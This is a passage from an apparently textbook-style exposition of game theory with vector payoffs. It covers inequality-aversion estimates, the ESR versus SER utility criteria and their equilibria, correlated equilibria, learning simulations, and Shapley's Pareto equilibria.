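The match with payoff vectors isn't exact, because a given matrix already reflects each person's own tastes rather than raw amounts. A transformation can also depend on who the other person is, whereas α and β are fixed numbers. Fehr and Schmidt accept that people probably care about inequality to a different degree with a friend than in business with a stranger, but the experiments they discuss all involve anonymous strangers.

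### How much people differ

Fehr and Schmidt did not measure α and β person by person. They chose a distribution to fit earlier experiments with the ultimatum game. For a responder, accepting a share s of less than half is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting it is worth 0, so the responder accepts only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α). This gives a value of α for each minimum that responders insist on:

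| α | Smallest acceptable share | Assumed proportion of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 30% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 30% |
| 4 | 4/9 | 10% |

Fehr and Schmidt assumed, based on proposers' offers, that β is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. Only this last group would cooperate with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma above. If two people meet at random, there is a 16% chance that both belong to it.

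Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) measured how much weight people put on their own money and on other people's in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*. They invited 200 students in Zurich to a laboratory, and 174 came back three months later. In each session, the students made 117 choices between two payoff vectors, each with an amount for themselves and an amount for an anonymous partner. The amount a student had to give up to change the partner's payoff varied. If the two weights add up to 1, a student who gives up one point so that the partner gets one more must put a weight of at least 0.5 on the partner's money. The researchers dropped 14 students whose choices were too inconsistent to analyse.

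Bruhin and colleagues then assumed that the remaining 160 students belonged to a small number of types, and used a statistical model to estimate each type's size and preferences together. Three types gave the clearest classification:

| Type | Proportion | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | Pays 86 cents to give the partner $1 | Pays 19 cents to give the partner $1 |
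| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | Pays 15 cents to give the partner $1 | Pays 7 cents to give the partner $1 |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | No clear willingness to pay | Pays 78 cents to take $1 from the partner |

When the researchers fitted a single set of preferences to everyone, they got a person who would pay 33 cents to give the partner a dollar when ahead and about 10 cents when behind. None of the three types behaves this way. Such a person would also never pay to reduce the partner's money, although up to 20% of students did so in some of the choices.

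Someone who is ahead and would pay up to 86 cents to give the other person a dollar has a β of about 0.46, and someone who would pay up to 15 cents has a β of about 0.13. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the strongly altruistic students would therefore cooperate with a cooperator. They are again about 40% of people, but unlike the 40% in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, they value the other person's money even when they are behind, so their α is negative, at about −0.16. They should cooperate if they think the other person is more than about 40% likely to cooperate. Someone with a β of 0.6 who dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead would need to think it at least 80% likely.

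Other studies have found different types. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) found an inequality-averse type, an altruistic type and a mostly selfish type in each of four data sets. Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type and no type that disliked inequality in both directions.

The disagreement about selfishness may come partly from how experiments classify people. A moderately altruistic person will look selfish in an experiment that offers no cheap way to help others, and Bruhin and colleagues suspect that this happened in earlier work. The absence of an inequality-averse type may be due to who took part. In a German panel of 3,500 people that they cite, roughly two thirds disliked inequality in both directions, and some evidence suggests that young, educated people dislike it less than others do.

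The Zurich students also could never choose an equal split, which may have affected their choices. In an ultimatum experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller, 71% of proposers chose (10, 10) over (17, 3), but only 33% chose (9, 11) over (17, 3). Fehr and Schmidt's formula can account for some of this drop. A player with α = β = 0.6 values (10, 10) at 10, (17, 3) at 8.6 and (9, 11) at 7.8, so they would choose (10, 10) over (17, 3) but not (9, 11) over (17, 3). But the proposers may also have considered which offers the responder would reject.

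*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) is the broadest summary of the estimates and covers 289 estimates of α or β from 40 articles. The average α is 0.47 (95% credible interval 0.30 to 0.64), and the average β is 0.33 (0.27 to 0.40). The distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed has nearly the same average β, 0.315, but a much higher average α, 0.85.

The estimates vary widely around these averages. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 are zero or negative, which means no dislike of being behind. Where a study estimated both parameters, α was larger than β only about 40% of the time, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Nunnari and Pozzi found some signs of selective reporting, but both averages stayed clearly above zero after they corrected for it.

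An average β of 0.33 is below the 0.4 needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An analyst who assumed every player had the average preferences would conclude that mutual defection is always the only equilibrium, which is wrong for a pair of strongly altruistic students.

### Do the estimates carry over to other games?

Parameters chosen to fit one game may predict another poorly, so Fehr and Schmidt also applied their ultimatum-game distribution to other experiments. In one such game, four players each decide how much to pay into a common pot, and every dollar paid in gives each player 50 cents. According to the model, a player will contribute only if their β is above 0.5, and one player with a lower β is enough to stop the others. The chance that all four have a β of 0.6 is less than 3%, so the model predicts almost no contributions. In the similar experiments that Fehr and Schmidt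 reviewed, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round.

If players can pay to punish one another, people who hate being behind are willing to punish those who keep their money, and this threat can make even selfish players contribute. The model implies that about 61% of randomly formed groups could sustain full contributions. In the experiment Fehr and Schmidt use for comparison, about 80% of participants contributed everything.

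The model does worse in the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. It predicts that people with a β below 0.5 will give nothing and people with a β above 0.5 will give half. In one experiment, 60% of participants gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt reply that the dislike of being ahead may grow faster than the gap, which would make intermediate gifts optimal. This fits the data, but it means a single β can't describe how these people trade their own money against someone else's.

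Matching the overall results of two games is also a fairly weak test, because the people who act fairly in one game might not be the ones who do so in the other. Bruhin and colleagues therefore checked whether their classification of each student predicted that student's choices in a series of trust games. In these games, the partner could settle for 600 points each or trust the student with 1,200. A trusted student could keep everything, or give up between 0 and 900 points so that the partner got 900. Personality, cognitive ability and demographics explained 5.9% of the variation in students' choices. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 34.9%, and adding a separate estimate for every student raised it only to 37.4%.

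Some predictions failed. One was that students who disliked being behind would never repay trust, but many did when it cost them fairly little. Another was that altruistic students would never punish anyone, but some punished a partner who had taken 900 points and left them 300 when both could have had 600.

Nunnari and Pozzi find a broader version of this problem. In games where both people make decisions, the average α, which measures how much people mind being behind, is about 0.83, compared with 0.24 when one person decides alone. The average β, which measures how much they mind being ahead, is 0.23 when both decide and 0.37 when one does. An analyst who uses preferences measured in dictator games to study a prisoner's dilemma is therefore likely to underestimate α and overestimate β.

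### Beliefs, intentions and small stakes

A person who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may be selfish, or may have a β of 0.6 and doubt that the other person will cooperate. Similarly, an ultimatum proposer who offers a third of the money may not care about fairness. If responders have the distribution of α that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 90% of them will accept a third, so the proposer gets 60% of the money on average. A proposer who offers a quarter gets only 45% on average, because more responders reject it.

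Beliefs may also explain why people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when experimenters call it the "community game" than when they call it the "Wall Street game". Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the friendlier name makes players more optimistic about each other. Players with a high enough β could then be in the cooperative equilibrium under one name and the uncooperative one under the other, with the same preferences. Dictator games remove the effect of these beliefs because the other person has no decision to make. Bruhin and colleagues used 39 choices of this kind in each session.

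Intentions are harder to account for using payoffs alone. In a 1995 experiment by Blount, some responders knew that the proposer had chosen the offer, while others knew that a random device had. Responders required significantly more when the proposer had chosen, although the possible payoffs were the same. Some still rejected unequal offers from the random device, so the amounts themselves matter to at least some people.

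Fehr and Schmidt reply that α can include a wish to punish unkind behaviour, and that α should stay constant across games in which people choose their offers deliberately. That may be enough to predict behaviour, but α then no longer measures only how someone trades their own money against another person's.

Bruhin and colleagues tried to separate students' concern about the amounts from their response to how the partner had behaved. In 78 of the choices in each session, the partner had first passed up another option, in a way that was either kind or unkind to the student. After kind treatment, strongly altruistic students who were ahead would pay $1.59 instead of 86 cents to give the partner a dollar. For the average student, the amounts mattered more than the partner's behavior, and the response to kindness was the least stable of the preferences between sessions. How people got the money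 can matter too. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews research on how merit, luck and equality of opportunity affect people's views about who should get what.

Laboratory stakes are usually small. The Zurich students earned an average of 52.50 Swiss francs in the first session, but the experimenters paid them for only three of their decisions, picked at random. In one choice, students could give up 360 points, worth 3.60 francs, so that their partner would get 120 more. Since each of the 117 choices had a 3 in 117 chance of counting, giving up those points cost a student about 9 centimes on average.

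Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that the size of the stakes doesn't matter, because multiplying both players' amounts by 100 multiplies every utility by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. They report that offers and rejections in ultimatum games follow the same pattern when the stakes are fairly high. This is better evidence about α than about β, since a proposer who offers half of a large sum may only fear that a lower offer would be rejected. The result therefore doesn't show that someone who would pay 15 cents to give a stranger a dollar would also pay $1,500 to give a stranger $10,000.

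## When utility depends on average payoffs

Suppose a commuter wants trips to be both fast and comfortable, and values speed x and comfort y at x × y. Half the trips are comfortable but slow, with the payoff vector (0, 2), and the other half are fast but uncomfortable, with the payoff vector (2, 0). Ropke and colleagues use these numbers to show that the commuter's utility depends on when we take the average:

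- Average utility (ESR) values each trip and then averages: ½ × (0 × 2) + ½ × (2 × 0) = 0.
- Utility of the average (SER, for "scalarised expected returns") averages the vectors and then values the result: the average is (1, 1), and 1 × 1 = 1.

The trade-off game uses ESR. Under SER, player i's utility from the strategies s is instead

uᵢ(Σ pᵢ(a) × s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ(aₙ)).

The definition of Nash equilibrium stays the same, with each player judging strategies by the chosen criterion.

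A player's average utility can be higher or lower than the utility of the average payoff vector. For example, a player who values vectors by the sum of their squared components, and is equally likely to get (4, 0) or (0, 4), has an average utility of 16, while the average vector (2, 2) has a utility of 8.

When utility is a weighted sum, the average utility equals the utility of the average payoff vector. If u(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y and the average vector is (x̄, ȳ), both equal w₁x̄ + w₂ȳ, because we can average a sum term by term. Every combination of strategies therefore has the same utility under both criteria, so the equilibria are the same. Ropke and colleagues point out that much of the older literature defined equilibria using average vectors but then analysed only weighted sums, so the difference between the criteria rarely came up.

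### One trip or a month of trips

Rădulescu and colleagues recommend ESR if the player cares about the payoff of a single play, and SER if the player repeats the game and cares about the average payoff. In the commuting game, suppose Y always takes the train, and X wants to travel as fast as possible without spending more than 11 a trip. If the limit applies to every trip, X can never afford a taxi alone, and spends 30 minutes on the train each day. If it applies to the monthly average, X can take a taxi on 40% of days. The average cost is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11, and the average time is 22 minutes.

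SER treats the average as exact, although in a real month it depends partly on luck. Suppose the commuter who multiplies speed by comfort makes n trips, and a fair coin decides whether each one is (0, 2) or (2, 0). If k of them are fast, the average vector is (2k/n, 2(n − k)/n), and the expected value of its product works out at

1 − 1/n.

For a single trip this is 0, the same as ESR. It rises to 0.5 for two trips and 0.95 for 20, and approaches the SER value of 1 as the number of trips grows. SER is therefore a good approximation only for someone who judges a long series of trips as a whole.

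### A game with no equilibrium

In the (Im)balancing act game, both players receive the same payoff vector, but Player 1's utility is the sum of its squared components and Player 2's is the product of the components. The game has equilibria under ESR, but Rădulescu and colleagues prove that it has none under SER, even in mixed strategies.

To see why, number the actions L = 0, M = 1 and R = 2. If Player 1 chooses action i and Player 2 chooses action j, both receive (4 − i − j, i + j). Let a and b be the averages of the numbers that Players 1 and 2 choose, each somewhere between 0 and 2. The average payoff vector is then (4 − a − b, a + b). Writing t for a + b, the utilities are

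u₁ = (4 − t)² + t² = 8 + 2(t − 2)²,

u₂ = (4 − t) × t = 4 − (t − 2)².

Player 2 wants t to be exactly 2, and can always achieve this by choosing b = 2 − a. Any equilibrium would therefore have t = 2. But this is the worst possible value for Player 1, who would gain by changing a in either direction. So there is no equilibrium.

If the players take turns making their best reply, they cycle forever. When Player 1 always plays L, Player 2 switches to R to get (2, 2). Player 1 then switches to R to get (0, 4), Player 2 switches to L, and Player 1 returns to L.

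The ESR equilibrium in which Player 2 plays M and Player 1 mixes L and R equally is not an equilibrium under SER. The average vector is (2, 2), which gives Player 1 a utility of 8, and Player 1 can get 10 by always playing L. Nash's existence proof doesn't apply under SER because Player 1's utility is no longer linear in Player 1's own probabilities.

### Turning mixed strategies into actions

Ropke and colleagues explain the failure by treating every mixed strategy as a single action, so that "L 30% of the time and R 70%" is one of infinitely many actions. A player's payoff from a combination of these actions is the utility of that player's average payoff vector. If the utility functions are continuous, meaning that they never jump, the result is a continuous game. Such a game always has an equilibrium if players can randomise over its actions, but it may have none in pure strategies. The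 pure equilibria of the continuous game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game under SER, so the original game may have none.

Ropke and colleagues then use known results about continuous games to prove that at least one equilibrium exists if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave, which means that a blend of two vectors is never worse than the worse of them. Suppose a player has two best replies, which lead to the average vectors v and w. Playing them in the proportions λ and 1 − λ leads to λv + (1 − λ)w, which is at least as good, so the mixture is also a best reply. The set of best replies therefore has no gaps, and a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that some strategies are best replies to each other. In the (Im)balancing act game, Player 1's best replies to M are "always L" and "always R" but no mixture of the two, so the theorem doesn't apply.

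Assuming that players like extremes does not help. Ropke and colleagues show this with a two-by-two game in which both players use the sum of squares, which is strictly convex:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 1: (2, 0); 2: (1, 0) | 1: (1, 0); 2: (0, 2) |
| **Player 1: B** | 1: (0, 1); 2: (2, 0) | 1: (0, 2); 2: (0, 1) |

Player 1 gets a utility of 4 if the actions match and 1 if they differ, and Player 2 gets the reverse, so there is no pure equilibrium. A player with a strictly convex utility function is willing to mix two actions only if both lead to the same average vector. There is no mixed equilibrium either, because action A always gives a player a nonzero payoff in the first objective only, and action B in the second only, so their average vectors always differ. Under ESR, the game is a version of matching pennies, and it is an equilibrium for both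 players to choose each action with probability 1/2.

*Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* also proves the converse, that any continuous game with convex action sets is equivalent to some multi-objective game under SER. The proof uses an "identity game", whose average payoff vector lists the probabilities with which the players choose their actions. If one player chooses between two actions with probabilities ½ and ½, and the other with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔, the average vector is (½, ½, ⅓, ⅔). The utility functions can then be any continuous functions of the strategies. Games under SER are therefore as varied as this class of continuous games, which helps to explain why they are harder to analyse than games under ESR.

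The paper uses this result to solve a problem in which two firms set prices between 1 and 30. Each firm has two actions, and its probability of choosing one of them represents its price. A simple learning method found both known equilibria, in which one firm charges about 2.17 and the other about 25.16. When the researchers raised the minimum price to 4, both firms settled at about 22.99, which is not an equilibrium of the original problem.

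### Tossing one coin for the whole month

A continuous game always has an equilibrium if players can randomise over its actions. A multi-objective game with continuous utility functions must therefore have one if players can randomise over their mixed strategies. *Bridging the Gap* calls this a hierarchical equilibrium. Each player randomly chooses a mixed strategy once, then keeps to it for the whole period.

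Tossing a coin once a month to choose an action can give a different utility from tossing it every day. Suppose one action always gives (3, 1), another always gives (1, 3), and the player's utility is the sum of the squares of the average payoffs. Tossing the coin every day gives an average of (2, 2), which has utility 8. Tossing it once and repeating the chosen action all month gives an average of (3, 1) or (1, 3), each with utility 10.

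In the (Im)balancing act game, Player 1 can toss a coin once to choose between "always L" and "always R", while Player 2 always plays M. Player 1 gets 10, the most that anyone can get against M. If Player 2's average action number is b, the expected utility is

½ × (4 − b)b + ½ × (2 − b)(2 + b) = 2 + 2b − b²,

which is highest at b = 1, where it equals 3. So neither player can gain by changing their plan. But Player 2 must be unable to respond during the month, since after a few days of L it would be better to switch to R. The paper suggests auctions in which bidders submit a strategy to an automated auctioneer and can't revise it between rounds.

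A month with a fixed number of rounds also has an equilibrium if players can react to earlier rounds. The month is then one large finite game, where each player chooses a plan for all the rounds and gets the utility of the month's average payoff vector. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, in which players may randomise over their plans. The result that the (Im)balancing act game has no equilibrium therefore depends on limiting each player to one fixed mix of actions, as well as on treating the average as exact.

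### Equilibria under one criterion but not the other

Even when a game has equilibria under both criteria, they can be entirely different. In an example from Ropke and colleagues, both players receive the same vector and have the same utility function, 0.1x + max(0, x) × max(0, y):

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | (1, 0), worth 0.1 | (0, 1), worth 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | (0, 1), worth 0 | (−10, 0), worth −1 |

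Under ESR, A is the better action whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play A. Under SER, a player facing A can do better by mixing. Playing A with probability q gives the average vector (q, 1 − q), which has utility 0.1q + q(1 − q). This peaks at 0.3025 when q = 0.55, about three times the utility of always playing A. The other player should keep playing A, because any use of B risks the −10. These strategies form an equilibrium, and swapping the players' roles gives another. The game therefore has at least two equilibria under SER, none of which is the single equilibrium under ESR.

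The two criteria are more closely related for pure equilibria. If nobody randomises, the average payoff vector is the vector in one cell, so both criteria give it the same utility. Ropke and colleagues use this to prove that every pure equilibrium under SER is also one under ESR. At a pure equilibrium under SER, no player gains by switching to another single action, so the same is true under ESR. Under ESR, a mixture is never better than the best single action in it, so no player gains by switching to a mixture either.

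The reverse fails in the example, where both players choosing A is an equilibrium only under ESR. It holds if every utility function is quasiconvex, meaning that a weighted average of two payoff vectors is never better than the better of the two. Mixing actions then can't beat the best single action under SER either, so ESR and SER have the same pure equilibria.

An analyst who knows that all the players have quasiconvex utility functions can therefore find the pure equilibria by building the trade-off game and checking every cell. Once utilities replace the vectors, the number of objectives doesn't affect how long the check takes. There may be no pure equilibrium, as in the two-by-two game with sums of squares. But if the trade-off game is of a type that always has one, such as Rosenthal's congestion games, the original game also has one under SER.

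These results assume that each cell contains a fixed vector. If traffic made a taxi's travel time random, even commuters who never randomised would face an average over several vectors, and a pure strategy could have different utilities under the two criteria.

### An athlete and a neighbour share a gym

Players in the same game can use different criteria. Ropke and colleagues imagine a small gym in an apartment building, with a treadmill and some weights. An athlete and a neighbour each decide whether to run or lift. Their payoff vectors list improvements in cardiovascular fitness and strength, and a workout is less effective if both want the same equipment:

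| | Athlete runs | Athlete lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour runs** | N: (4, 1); A: (4, 1) | N: (5, 1); A: (1, 4) |
| **Neighbour lifts** | N: (1, 4); A: (5, 1) | N: (1, 3); A: (1, 3) |

The neighbour comes only occasionally and cares about each workout, so ESR fits. The neighbour's utility function is x² + y. Running is worth 17 or 26 to the neighbour, depending on what the athlete does, and lifting is worth 5 or 4, so the neighbour always runs.

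The athlete trains regularly and wants a balanced programme, so SER fits, and the utility function is x × y. If the athlete runs a fraction q of the time, the average vector is (1 + 3q, 4 − 3q). The product is highest when the two amounts are equal, at q = ½, which gives (2.5, 2.5) and a utility of 6.25. In the only equilibrium, the neighbour runs every time and the athlete divides their workouts equally between running and lifting.

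If we had used ESR for both players, running, lifting and every mixture of the two would have been worth 4 to the athlete, so the trade-off game would have given the athlete no reason to vary their training. The athlete's highest utility in any cell of that game is 5, which is less than the athlete actually gets by mixing.

An analyst may not know which criterion each player uses. Ropke and colleagues show that this doesn't matter for a pure equilibrium under SER, because it remains an equilibrium if any of the players switch to ESR. If all the utility functions are quasiconvex, the pure equilibria are the same whichever criterion each player uses. The criterion matters in the gym example because the athlete's utility function, a product, isn't quasiconvex.

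### Is it rational to value an average that never happens?

An expected-utility theorist could object that SER violates the independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The commuter who multiplies speed by comfort is indifferent between a sure (0, 2) and a sure (2, 0), since both are worth 0. Independence requires the commuter to stay indifferent when we mix each option half and half with (2, 0). The first mixture is an equal chance of (0, 2) and (2, 0). Its average is (1, 1), so it is worth 1 under SER, while the second mixture is a sure (2, 0), worth 0.

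The objection has a good answer for a month of trips, because the halves are shares of the month's trips and the commuter experiences both. If we take the month's average vector as the outcome, the commuter can satisfy independence when choosing between gambles over whole months. For a single trip, the halves are probabilities, and the commuter will get either (0, 2) or (2, 0), never (1, 1). It's therefore hard to see why a coin toss between two worthless trips should be worth anything.

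Some people seem to value randomising for its own sake. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) describes an experiment by Coombs and Huang in which participants ranked two lotteries and a mixture of them. The rankings were inconsistent with independence in 45% of observations. Of these, 59% fitted a taste for mixing and 41% fitted a distaste for it.

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, show a problem with a taste for mixing. They consider a person who is indifferent between two lotteries but prefers tossing a coin to choose between them. Once the coin has landed, this person would apparently rather toss it again than accept the result. The economist Mark Machina replied that the risk a person has already taken can affect what they want next, so they may be content to follow the coin.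 This is easy to accept for the athlete, who has good reason to run today after lifting yesterday, but less convincing for someone who works out only once.

Someone with a quasiconvex utility function avoids this problem, because they never need to randomise. Jerry Green argued that people whose preferences over lotteries are not quasiconvex can be led to accept a series of gambles that leaves them with worse prospects than refusing them all would. But quasiconcavity is the condition that guarantees an equilibrium under SER. Dekel and colleagues find that the usual existence proof needs both quasiconvexity and quasiconcavity if players must be willing to carry out whatever their coin tosses select and their tastes don't change after the toss. A weighted sum satisfies both conditions, but it also makes SER and ESR the same.

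Crawford instead changes the definition of equilibrium. In the paper's main example, players compete for money in a game like matching pennies, except that the two ways of matching have different prizes. If at least one player strictly dislikes mixing, the game has no Nash equilibrium. Crawford proposes an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which players need not randomise. Each player is uncertain what the other will do, but considers possible only strategies that are best replies to the other's beliefs. Crawford proves that every finite game has such an equilibrium if preferences are continuous, and notes that the result extends to vector outcomes.

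In the (Im)balancing act game, Player 2 can play M while believing that Player 1 is equally likely to play L or R. Player 2 then expects an average vector of (2, 2), which is worth 4, the highest utility Player 2 can get. Player 1, who expects M, is happy with either L or R, since both are worth 10. This is a plausible solution if the game is played once, but over a month of repeated play, Player 2 would notice if Player 1 always chose L.

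Dekel and colleagues reach a similar result by asking how players think about randomising. If players see themselves as moving first, they value each of their own actions against the other player's mixture, and are indifferent between two equally good actions and a coin toss between them. An equilibrium then exists even if their judgements of the other's mixture violate independence. If they see themselves as moving second, they judge their own mixture separately for each action the other might take, and there may be no equilibrium. The order in which players imagine the moves would not matter if they maximised expected utility.

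### Following a signal

Players can sometimes do better by following a shared signal, such as a traffic light. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each gets an average of 4⅔. A mediator could instead recommend that both swerve half the time, that only the first driver swerves a quarter of the time, and that only the second swerves a quarter of the time. Each driver hears only their own recommendation. Neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys, and both get an average of 5¼. This is called a correlated equilibrium.

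Rădulescu and colleagues define two versions of correlated equilibrium for players who use SER. In a single-signal equilibrium, players judge the average payoff vector given the recommendation they received. This makes sense if one signal lasts for the whole period that matters to them. For example, an electricity price might stay fixed for an hour while households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance. In a multi-signal equilibrium, the recommendation changes every round, and players judge the average payoff vector across all recommendations.

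For the (Im)balancing act game, Rădulescu and colleagues propose recommending L to Player 1 three quarters of the time and R otherwise, and always recommending M to Player 2. This satisfies their single-signal definition:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, told L or R** | (3, 1), worth 10 | (2, 2), worth 8 | (1, 3), worth 10 |
| **Player 2, told M** | (3.5, 0.5), worth 1.75 | (2.5, 1.5), worth 3.75 | (1.5, 2.5), worth 3.75 |

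The definition covers only switches from one action to another, but Player 2 could do better by mixing M and R equally, which gives an average payoff of (2, 2) and a utility of 4. Recommending L and R with equal frequency solves this problem, because M alone then gives Player 2 an average of (2, 2). The result matches the equilibrium in beliefs.

Rădulescu and colleagues leave open whether a single-signal equilibrium always exists. It does when utility functions are continuous, by the same reasoning as for players who see themselves as moving first. There are always mixed strategies in which every action a player might use is at least as good, against the others' mixed strategies, as any other single action. If a mediator draws each player's recommendation independently from these strategies, no player can gain by switching to another action.

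A multi-signal equilibrium need not exist. Under the recommendations in the table, Player 1's average over all signals is (2.5, 1.5), which gives a utility of 8.5, but Player 1 could get 10 by ignoring the signals and always playing L. No other set of recommendations is an equilibrium in this game either. The average vector is still (4 − t, t), where t is the sum of the two players' average action numbers. Player 1 can make t differ from 2 by at least 1 by always playing L or always playing R. Player 2 can bring t within ½ of 2 by always playing the best of L, M and R for that purpose. In an equilibrium, t would therefore have to differ from 2 by at least 1 and by at most ½, which is impossible.

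### What learning players did

Rădulescu and colleagues also tested these ideas with simulated players. Each player kept an estimate of the average payoff vector from each action, moved it 5% of the way towards every new result, and used the estimates to calculate the best mixed strategy under SER. Players chose actions at random 10% of the time at first, and gradually less often. When there were signals, players followed them for the first 500 rounds and then chose freely. Each experiment had 100 runs of 10,000 rounds.

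| Game | No signals | Judging each signal separately | Judging the average over all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(Im)balancing act** | Did not settle | Returned to the recommendations | Drifted away from them |
| **Same game without M** | Did not settle | Matched the recommended frequencies | Drifted away from them |
| **A third game** | Usually settled in one of three cells | Followed the recommendations | Followed the recommendations |

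In the (Im)balancing act game without signals, play kept cycling, mostly among cells that give (2, 2), the payoff Player 2 likes best. When players judged their average payoffs over all signals, Player 2 gradually replaced M with R to balance Player 1's frequent choice of L. Player 1 then tried to move to R as well, with less success.

The results for players who judged each signal separately are harder to interpret. In the (Im)balancing act game, Player 2 stuck to M, although mixing it with R would have been better, possibly because the players explored very little. After the first 500 rounds, each made only about 100 random choices, a third of them R, so Player 2's estimate for R may have been inaccurate. In the game without M, the mediator recommended all four cells equally often. Players who ignored the signals and tossed coins would have produced the same frequencies, so the frequencies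 alone are weak evidence that the players followed the recommendations.

The third game uses the same two utility functions and gives both players these vectors:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| **Player 1: R** | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

Rădulescu and colleagues list (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R) as equilibria. All three are equilibria under ESR, but only (M, M) is one under SER. If Player 1 always plays L, Player 2 gets a utility of 4 by always playing L. Playing M one time in six and L otherwise gives an average payoff of about (3.5, 1.17), which has a utility of about 4.08. Player 2 can gain in a similar way at (R, R). Without signals, the simulated players still ended up in one of the three listed cells about 95% of the time, perhaps because these gains are small.

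Player 1 prefers (L, L) and Player 2 prefers (M, M), so the mediator recommended each outcome half the time. Average utilities rose from 13.98 to 14.99 for Player 1 and from 4.38 to 5 for Player 2. These figures are averages of the utilities from individual rounds, as in ESR. Under SER, an equal split between the two outcomes has an average payoff vector of (3.5, 1.5), which gives utilities of 14.5 for Player 1 and 5.25 for Player 2.

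Players can also coordinate without a mediator. *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (Röpke, 2023) describes experiments in which players took turns committing to a strategy before the other responded. Self-interested players learned one strategy for leading and another for following, and alternated between them. A follow-up study showed that repeating such a cycle can be rational for both players.

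## Equilibria when trade-offs are left open

Every equilibrium so far depends on the players' utility functions, which sometimes nobody can specify. Shapley wrote in 1956 about games whose payoffs consist of men, ships and money of unknown relative value. One player wants more of every component and the other wants less, but neither has an opinion about which component matters most.

Shapley's paper appeared in 1959 with a note by Rigby, whose group had failed to find an exchange rate between delays and losses. Rigby warned readers not to expect a single solution, because a vector payoff in such a model means the analyst has not settled a question on which the model depends. The theory could have helped the group rule out some pairs of strategies and ask sharper questions about the exchange rate.

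Also in 1956, David Blackwell asked which sets of vectors a player can steer the long-run average payoff into over many rounds, whatever the opponent does. Hamel and Löhne (2017) explain in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* that Blackwell's "approachable set" replaces the single value of an ordinary zero-sum game.

### Strong and weak equilibria

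In a Pareto equilibrium, no player alone can move to a payoff vector that dominates their current one. Shapley called this a strong equilibrium point. In a weak equilibrium point, no player alone can move to a vector that is better on *every* objective.

Suppose a player can choose between (0, 0) and (1, 0). Staying at (0, 0) passes the weak test, because moving would improve only one objective, but it fails the strong test. Every strong equilibrium is also weak.

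When players randomise, both definitions compare average payoff vectors. Shapley assumes that players value a lottery over vectors exactly as much as its average vector, which is also the assumption behind SER.

### The weighting theorem

Shapley's main result is that a combination of strategies is a Pareto equilibrium exactly when we can give each player strictly positive weights that make it a Nash equilibrium of the resulting trade-off game. The players may need different weights.

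Any Nash equilibrium of a game with positive weights is a Pareto equilibrium of the original multi-objective game. If a player could move to a dominating vector, at least one objective would rise and none would fall, so the player's weighted sum would also rise, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium. Since every finite weighted game has a Nash equilibrium, every finite multi-objective game has a Pareto equilibrium.

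The other half starts from a Pareto equilibrium and looks for the weights. Hold everyone's strategy fixed except one player's. Each of that player's actions then leads to some average payoff vector, and by mixing actions the player can reach any blend of these vectors. With two objectives, the reachable vectors fill a polygon. Nothing in the polygon dominates the player's present vector v, so v lies on its upper right boundary, and we can draw a downward-sloping line through v that has the whole polygon on or below it. If the line is

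w₁x + w₂y = constant,

then both weights are positive and no reachable vector has a higher weighted sum than v. The player's strategy is therefore a best response for someone with these weights. Repeating this for every player gives the required game.

In the commuting game, if Y always takes the train, X's polygon of reachable payoffs is just the line segment from (−20, −10) to (−5, −30). If X mixes taxi and train, the line has to run along this segment, which gives a weight of 4/7 on cost and 3/7 on time. If X always takes a taxi, the line can pivot around the endpoint (−20, −10), so any positive weight on cost up to 4/7 works.

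The proof needs the polygon's straight edges. If the reachable vectors filled a round disc, no reachable vector would dominate the point at the top, but the only line touching the disc there is horizontal, which gives the first objective a weight of zero. Weak equilibria don't need straight edges, because they correspond to weights that can be zero as long as each player has at least one positive weight.

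Only the ratios between a player's weights matter, so with two objectives each player has one free number. The table that solved the commuting game for every pair of weights therefore also shows its Pareto equilibria. Rigby noted that two players with K + 1 objectives have 2K free numbers between them. In a game like Rigby's, where the players want opposite things, an analyst could save work by giving both players the same weights and solving only zero-sum games, but this finds only some of the equilibria.

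Shapley added that the theorem also holds when the players' payoffs are not opposed, but he found the argument for this kind of solution less compelling in that setting.

### Players with gaps in their preferences

Players who rank vectors only by dominance have incomplete preferences, but preferences can be incomplete in many other ways. For example, someone may be sure that a minute is worth more than 0.50 and less than 2, but have no view on where in that range its value lies.

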